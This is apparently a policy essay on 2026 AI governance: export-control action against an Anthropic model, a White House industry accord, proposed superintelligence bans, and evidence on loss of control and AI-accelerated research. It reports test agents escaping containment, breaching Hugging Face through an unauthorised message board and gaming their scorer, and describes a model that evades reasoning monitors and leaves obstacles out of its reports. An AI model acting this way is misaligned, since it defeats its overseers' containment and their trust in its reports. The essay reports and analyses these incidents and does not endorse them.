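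The administration's stated reason was that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models, bypassing their safeguards to use them for hacking. Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company said recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

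Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how serious the weakness was, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger and Kessler in defending his department.

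The legal basis is easier to assess, and it looks thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A regulation that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

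The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order required a licence for foreigners from every country, including Canada. It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. People who use Fable send it questions and receive answers, but they never obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

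The government's best answer would be that a foreign company with access to a model could use it to train a cheaper copy, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this answer hard to square with the export rules, which do not treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the program to the code. The essay concludes that the order's legal backing is "novel and uncertain". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

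The government relented without a court ruling. On 26 June it allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company promised to let federal testers examine frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

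### What the order does to the case against rules

In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious and "custodial" government in two directives from that month, the executive order of 2 June and a national security memorandum issued four days later. The access order, which can look like a further step in that direction or a reversal of everything Trump had promised, governed who could use a finished model. Anthropic remained free to train a stronger one, and the stated fear was of human hackers, not of a model acting for itself. A government that regards AI as a national asset in a race with China could want companies to build it quickly and still want to keep foreigners away from it. On that reading, the order is much less of an exception to Trump's approach.

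The June order is harder to reconcile with the fear of overbearing regulators. Commerce acted by private letter, without warning, and Kessler told Congress that the order had needed no review by other departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was now made through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the June order, but nobody can rule it out because the process has no published criteria.

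Governments can restrict AI companies without an AI law, though people who distrust regulators often assume otherwise. In June 2026 the United States had no federal law for blocking a dangerous model, but officials blocked one using a law written for other purposes. Kessler openly connected this to the voluntary scheme, saying companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not cooperate.

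So the choice may be whether officials hold this power under a statute or without one. Even on the day it had to switch off its best products, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The best reply to Andreessen seems to be that if officials are going to have this power in an emergency, people who fear its abuse should want a law that limits it, with published tests and a right of appeal.

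The affair lends some support to the signatories of the open-weights letter, which appeared a few weeks later. Washington had switched off a closed model for every customer in the world with a single letter, and no government could have done that to a model people had already downloaded. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government began to assess the effects of losing access to American models. But governments' inability to switch off a downloaded model is alarming if the model turns out to be dangerous.

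### Vance's confidence and Trump's qualifications

Vance gave the most confident statement of the administration's view. He told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that when a large company asks for safety rules, people should ask whom those rules would benefit. That July the White House published an AI Action Plan, which cites Vance's speech in a footnote. Chiang quotes the plan's goal as "global AI dominance".

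Trump has been less consistent, and he concedes more. In early July 2026 he said, "You need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible," according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Trump Wants as Few AI Guardrails as Possible* (Goddard, 2026). In September he claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

That remark contains a real theory of government, in which a leader who can act at once protects people better than rules that may be out of date before they take effect. The June order shows how quickly an administration can act, but it also shows the theory's weakness, because the president depends on officials to tell him which models are dangerous, and the American testing body has far less money than the British one. This protection also lasts only as long as the president is in office, and Americans who trust Trump with such discretion might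 not trust his successor with it.

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump promised to encourage AI and rejected global control of it. He also announced that American government documents would call it "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. An executive order a week later told agencies to use the new name where the law allowed and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Some campaigners want to ban superintelligence as researchers use the word. If American law applies the word to every chatbot, they could sound as if they want to ban ChatGPT.

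Trump returned to the subject at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. He called AI "almost completely good", but added that "it's got some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing those bad elements". He did not specify them in that passage.

Reports of Trump's next sentence differ. Hindustan Times quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes "globalist regulation". The second version would leave more room for American rules and fits better with his other remarks about foreign control. But in both versions he then opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". Managing the bad elements of a technology without controlling any of it is difficult, and Trump has not explained how he would do so.

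Some of Trump's own supporters want much more oversight. In May, more than 60 of his allies asked him in a letter to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes their objection to "unelected elites" who "experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability". Vance's suspicion of big companies that ask for rules comes from much the same populism, but it leads him to oppose giving them the rules they want, while the signatories think the government should not trust these companies without rules.

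### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of commitments. The six were Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and others attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

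The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking "in unintended ways".
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
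- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

They also promised to meet regularly to set common standards. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but legally it is only a voluntary commitment. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

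That is a little unfair, because the third layer brings in outsiders, and the first applies before release and so would cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. But the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or report them to the government.

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's safeguards do not work on a model worth billions of dollars. The auditor tells the board committee, whose members owe their duties to shareholders, and the committee decides whether to delay the release. If it decides badly, the public may never learn that there was a decision. Company accounts pass through a similar chain of controls, but the law requires companies to publish their accounts and punishes fraud.

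The accord is weak, but it is awkward for anyone who says that loss of control is a fantasy, because Trump and Huang signed a document that treats models hacking by themselves as something companies must prevent. Trump was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but gave no names or details.

### Doubting the danger, distrusting the remedy

Of the industry figures, Yann LeCun and Andreessen have most plainly doubted the danger itself. LeCun ridiculed the extinction warnings of 2023, and Andreessen has called the people who make them "a cult". Sacks sounded similar in October 2025, when he thought the predictions of doom had already failed, but by August 2026 he was calling frontier AI too powerful to centralise. That suggests he no longer sees AI as an ordinary product, even if he worries more about powerful people than about AI escaping human control.

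Zuckerberg and Huang are better described as distrusting the proposed remedy. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence that AI "will work as intended". This suggests he sees some need for controls, at least when companies run them. Huang signed the same text but disagreed with Amodei's September call to slow frontier AI development. His company sells chips to much of the industry, so slower development would probably reduce its sales. Huang's commercial interests are as much a reason to examine his objections carefully as Amodei's are to examine his proposals.

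What should change a critic's mind depends on their objection. More incidents like the attack on Hugging Face ought to worry someone who doubts the danger. They may not persuade someone who thinks regulators are slow, partisan or easy to capture, and who might feel vindicated by the June order. That person needs to see better-designed regulation, such as rules that apply only to the largest developers, tests with published criteria, and deadlines that the testers must meet.

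In November, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, used the language of human control against Amodei, writing that people should not accept a handover of society to AI. Amodei had told the New York Times in February that in some vital cases people would want to hand things over. He now called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to give up their free will to AI, Antena 3 reports, and accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while changing nothing in their products.

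Both men were talking about a danger that safety tests would not catch. People could willingly hand control, one decision at a time, to systems that follow instructions exactly and perform better than a person would. Competition encourages this, because a company that lets AI decide at once will often beat one that waits for a manager to read the file. Wang's warning is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that the market should set the pace.

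## Those who want development halted

People who want development halted think nobody should build superintelligence until somebody has shown that it is safe, because several founders say it might kill everyone. Jensen Huang would instead require proof of danger before stopping. He disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down, but he has said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that he also called such fears a distraction. If governments wait for proof of danger, they may get it only when people can no longer shut anything down.

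People who want development halted think slowing it is not enough, because companies would still reach superintelligence, only later. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than "just ease up on the gas pedal" (Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

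### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the fullest case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Those who want development halted begin their argument with how AI is made. Developers run a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well at its tasks, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can yet read the model's goals from those numbers. Training on long, difficult tasks favours models that keep pursuing a goal when they meet obstacles. A model doesn't need feelings about the goal to do this, just as a chess program defends its queen without having any.

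Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence will probably not pursue the goal its developers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented contraception and sweeteners that supply no energy. They expect a similar gap between what training rewards and what a superintelligence would pursue once it had more options. Even without hating anyone, it would have reasons to act against people, who would be using energy and materials it could use and might try to switch it off or build a rival. It would also be better than people at planning for a conflict.

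They reject a mere slowdown because developers would get only one attempt. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail. AI developers can test their methods on models too weak to take over, but at some point they must rely on those methods with a model that is strong enough, and a mistake then might leave nobody to correct it. More months of testing weaker models would not remove that problem.

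The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of the argument. Developers can inspect and retrain their models, though imperfectly, which evolution could not do with its products. If AI improves in small steps, developers can also test their methods on each generation before building a slightly stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a model clever enough to recognise a test can pass it without sharing its developers' aims. Their book is more convincing when it argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely than when it argues that building it is certain to kill everyone.

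The case for a halt doesn't depend on certainty that AI will kill everyone, just as no regulator would need certainty of a crash to refuse an aircraft a license. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

### A prohibition with no end date

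On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories wanted governments to keep the ban until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon were among those who signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The 2023 extinction statement had drawn wide support partly because it proposed no remedy, so agreement on a remedy among people with such different views is more impressive.

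The open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. A signatory of the new statement stressed in Asia Times that it did not call for another temporary pause. The prohibition would end only when both conditions were met, which might never happen, whereas a timed pause ends on its date even if researchers have learned nothing. The second condition would also let the public refuse a superintelligence that scientists considered perfectly safe, so it addresses Altman's worry about people losing their say to machines that obey them.

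The statement names nobody to judge when the conditions hold. AI researchers disagree so much about the danger that "broad consensus" could mean almost anything, and public support might rise and fall (a later section covers polls on a ban). It would also be hard in practice to reach consensus about machines that nobody is allowed to build. Amodei thinks researchers learned little about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023. Supporters of a halt can reply that researchers still have plenty to study in existing models, which they don't yet understand.

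Those who want a halt disagree with Amodei less than the slogans suggest. His fifth principle would block models that cross certain thresholds unless safety had kept up, and a regulator who demanded strong enough proof of safety would in effect impose a halt. The two sides differ mainly about how much proof to require and whether today's models are already too close to being dangerous to allow another generation.

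### The bill behind Sanders and Ansari

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has written safety rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it. For violations, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years and companies could have to surrender their technology to be destroyed, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

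The definition of superintelligence has shifted. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any AI able to "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some models already on sale might fit that description. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a stricter definition in the House bill, which covers AI that surpasses people across most fields or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity.

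The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause. Unless the bill makes exceptions, a company that found a dangerous flaw in a model already on the market could not retrain the model to fix it. The length of the pause would also depend on the president, who would nominate the secretary. A president who disliked the law could shorten the pause by filling the department quickly and having it write weak rules.

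Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was one of the House bill's original sponsors. The day after the midterm elections of 3 November, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January, she demanded that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". On 22 November, after Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that superintelligence was arriving, she wrote that action "can't wait until 2027". Common Dreams quotes Sanders calling the same day for the pause and the ban, along with a national moratorium on data centres. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a separate bill for that moratorium in March.

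Neither version of the superintelligence bill has left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a "national emergency", and he plans to reintroduce his bill in January (Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026)). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even a united Democratic Party could not pass the bill alone, because it would need 60 senators to end a filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override Trump's veto.

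### Westminster's version

In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called for a moratorium in February. On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaigning non-profit ControlAI had drafted.

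Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by whether a system can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat the authorities, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This test describes the feared outcome better than a count of computing operations does, but an inspector can't apply it to a model that nobody has trained yet. The bill would therefore also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could contribute to a superintelligence, and in practice enforcement would rely mostly on this power.

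The bill was due for a second reading on 13 November, but it lacks government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. Burnham's ministers were still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

### Warnings from inside the companies

Sobel introduced his bill the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

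In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), critics say such warnings are hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations and attract rules that favour them. Coxon is a poor example, because Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest and he left after four. Axios conceded that the insiders' vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", which is a better reason to treat them with caution than the suggestion of greed.

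Jacob Coxon's accusation was narrower than the coverage implied. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports him saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared, though, that the race would push it to do so. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and he suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which is much less than Sanders wants.

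Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He stayed at the company. Like Amodei and his critics, he and Coxon agree about the risk but disagree about whether a careful person should take part in developing AI.

Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, which goes further than the July letter on slowing automated AI development, signed by more than 1,300 frontier-company employees. On 24 November, Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their unreleased models were too powerful for the public. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some wanted to keep future models for internal use, others wanted to stop training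 them, and some thought the problems could be fixed.

The employees had two technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to game the tests and get around restrictions. The second was that the most advanced internal models reportedly hide their reasoning or give explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, developers are losing one of their main ways of noticing the first problem. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted similar behavior, but the anonymous accounts do not show how often it happens or how many employees want training to stop.

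An Anthropic spokesperson answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The spokesperson was defending the company's approach to releases, but the argument also supports a halt. If neither release nor internal use is safe, the remaining choices are to fix the model or not to train it.

### Could anyone enforce a halt?

Yudkowsky and Soares would enforce a halt by controlling the most advanced chips. Only a few companies make them, and the data centres that hold them in large numbers are hard to hide. Their proposed treaty would have governments gather these chips in places that inspectors could monitor. Anyone keeping chips elsewhere would face a limit, which they suggest could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

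That limit is far stricter than the Sanders bill's threshold. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at about 40% of their top speed, would take roughly a century to perform 10²⁵ operations. A thousand of these chips would take less than ten months.

The margin is wide to allow for more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over four years, and someone could then build it below the bill's original threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore also forbid research into more efficient AI. This is probably the least attractive part of their plan, since governments would have to police what scientists study and publish. Without it, though, inspectors would have to keep lowering the chip limit until it covered ordinary computers.

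They also propose that the treaty's members destroy a data centre by force, as a last resort, if a country refuses to stop. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain could reasonably accept the risk of war. The choice is harder at Hubinger's estimate of 10%, because a war between nuclear powers could itself kill hundreds of millions of people.

### China and the treaty

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, doubts that China would follow American limits. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports Casar's reply that a pause would show China the United States was serious about an "enforceable and verifiable treaty". Casar added that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow them too.

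Casar is partly right. A company can catch up with the leader by copying, but it needs its own research to overtake. Amodei estimates that China is six to 12 months behind, so a pause might give negotiators about a year before China caught up. After that, without a treaty, the United States would have to choose between resuming development and falling behind.

Sanders has compared the treaty he wants to the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 the two countries gave up missiles that inspectors could count, and each kept enough other weapons to deter the other. Trump and Xi may find it harder to give up a possible advantage that neither has yet had. Hunt's answer in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* is that no country has an interest in winning the AI race, because a military power could lose control of its own AI systems. He also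 notes that Hassabis said at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wants an American ban on superintelligence to come with a policy to "prevent and deter" it everywhere. He overstates his case when he argues that merely slowing down "would do nothing" about extinction, since a slower race would leave more time to negotiate the ban he wants (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

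### What a halt would cost

Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that when Ansari posted her demands after the elections, a user who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Supporters of a ban usually reply that they would leave useful AI alone. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, and Miotti says he wants development for science and defence to continue.

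That reply suits Sobel's bill better than Casar's. Existing products would survive the American pause, but companies could not improve any model above the threshold. That includes general models that medical researchers use, so the patient might lose something.

A supporter of a halt could answer that if it removed a risk as large as Hubinger's 10%, it would save far more lives than would be lost by delaying cures for a few years. If the halt only postponed superintelligence, or left a less careful developer to build it, patients would still wait longer for cures, but in exchange for much less protection.

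## Whether loss of control is near enough to justify the warnings

Whether to halt AI development, slow it or leave it alone depends a good deal on how soon people might lose control of AI. Leaders who warn of this danger tend to conflate three claims: that attackers already use AI to do harm, that AI agents already act outside their instructions, and that AI may soon build its own successors without human help. Any of these could be true even if the others were false.

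The claim about attackers is the best supported, and November's attack on the British benefits ministry is probably an example. But hackers who use AI successfully have it under control, so the case for fearing a loss of control has to rest on what AI agents do without instructions and how fast AI is taking over AI research.

### Agents that act outside their instructions

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) dates the incident to 7–13 July and reports that about 700 of the about 1,200 agents joined the attack. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared an unauthorised message board.

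Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had gone into Hugging Face's datasets looking for answers to the test. Greenblatt, one of three outside investigators, later said that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

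That is reassuring about malice, but people who fear a loss of control don't usually expect malice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces models that keep pursuing a goal when they meet obstacles, and here the agents treated their containment as an obstacle. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were at odds with the goals of their assigned tasks, so it is hard to dismiss the breach as a tool doing what its user asked.

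It is also easy to overstate what the breach shows. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company used only internally. The test also encouraged hacking, so the breach is weak evidence about how an ordinary product behaves in an office. OpenAI lost control of the agents for several days but regained it when people stopped them.

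Better supervision might have prevented even that. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report that its agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. The company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A sceptic can fairly conclude that carelessness caused much of the trouble. But the same companies would control more capable models, under more commercial pressure, so carelessness is part of the danger.

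On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April, Anadolu Agency reported. If the tests were misconfigured, the incidents are better evidence that people fail to set up barriers than that models can defeat them. But they make it harder to treat the Hugging Face breach as peculiar to one company's model.

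Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say why its agents behaved as they did. The three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for inquiries in which investigators could reproduce an agent's behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also wants developers to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Without such work, a company that blocks the route its agents took last time cannot know whether the next model will try another.

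Such behaviour may also be getting harder to notice. OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November with the latest Astra model. In passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company says the model shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it more often leaves known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but he does not expect that to last.

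### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic says that in August Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If the projects Claude led were the easy ones, the company might hardly have sped up. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the company's pace caused by AI.

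METR published stronger evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If both central estimates are right, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7.

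METR's figure is not far from Anthropic's own estimates. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic found no doubling in its September card but still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Its later card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The exclusion of unreleased models also explains why well-informed outsiders could see nothing unusual. Anyone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

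People still direct the research, so it is well short of full recursive self-improvement. METR found that most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, although it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

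Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" this definition. METR's estimate of 1.9 times falls just short, but its margin of error is too wide to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

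### Reasons to doubt the measurement

METR acknowledges several weaknesses. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on the vaguer work that most people do. The years used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. But the estimate would soon be too low if AI took over more of the research.

The redactions are a bigger problem, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish said it was commercially sensitive and would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a sensible reason for secrecy if the danger is real, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that the report appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors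 might well pay more for a company whose product builds better versions of itself.

One finding counts against the suspicion of hype. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company trying to impress investors would be more likely to overstate it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access to the models and free use of them.

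Other sceptics suspect that spending on computing power explains the speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing faster than its models' capabilities. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That answers much of the objection, but it leaves out the computing power a company needs to run experiments and the AI assistants.

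The other companies have published less. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement on the company's own scale. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. Their remarks included no figures. They suggest that Anthropic is not alone, but nobody has examined Google the way METR examined Anthropic.

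### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

A doubled pace would be manageable if it rose no further, but each gain could speed up the next. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation of METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence.

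Her argument starts with how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find more efficient methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply half of total progress, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

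Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which means multiplying labour by the square of the desired speed-up. To make methods improve two to three times as fast, AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by four to nine. She raises this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

That matches informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called the polls very weak evidence, though. It had already warned in May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's figure is also sensitive to her assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the four-to-nine range would fall to roughly three to five.

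Even if she is right about the tenfold gain, people can draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who expects an explosion can take it as evidence that AI already does an enormous amount of research and will do more. A sceptic could reply that ten times the labour has only doubled the pace, so something else must be holding research back, probably computing power for experiments. AI assistants can make better use of the available chips, but they can't supply more.

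Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe what determines whether the gains from AI improving itself grow or shrink with each round. At each step of the loop, they ask how much a 1% improvement in one thing, such as AI capability, raises the next, such as the speed of research. Multiplying these effects gives the strength of the whole loop. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains shrink towards zero and total 20%. If a 10% improvement leads to a further 12% instead, each round is larger than the one before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research, and calls the result a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do with a disease. This number is 0.5 in the first example and 1.2 in the second.

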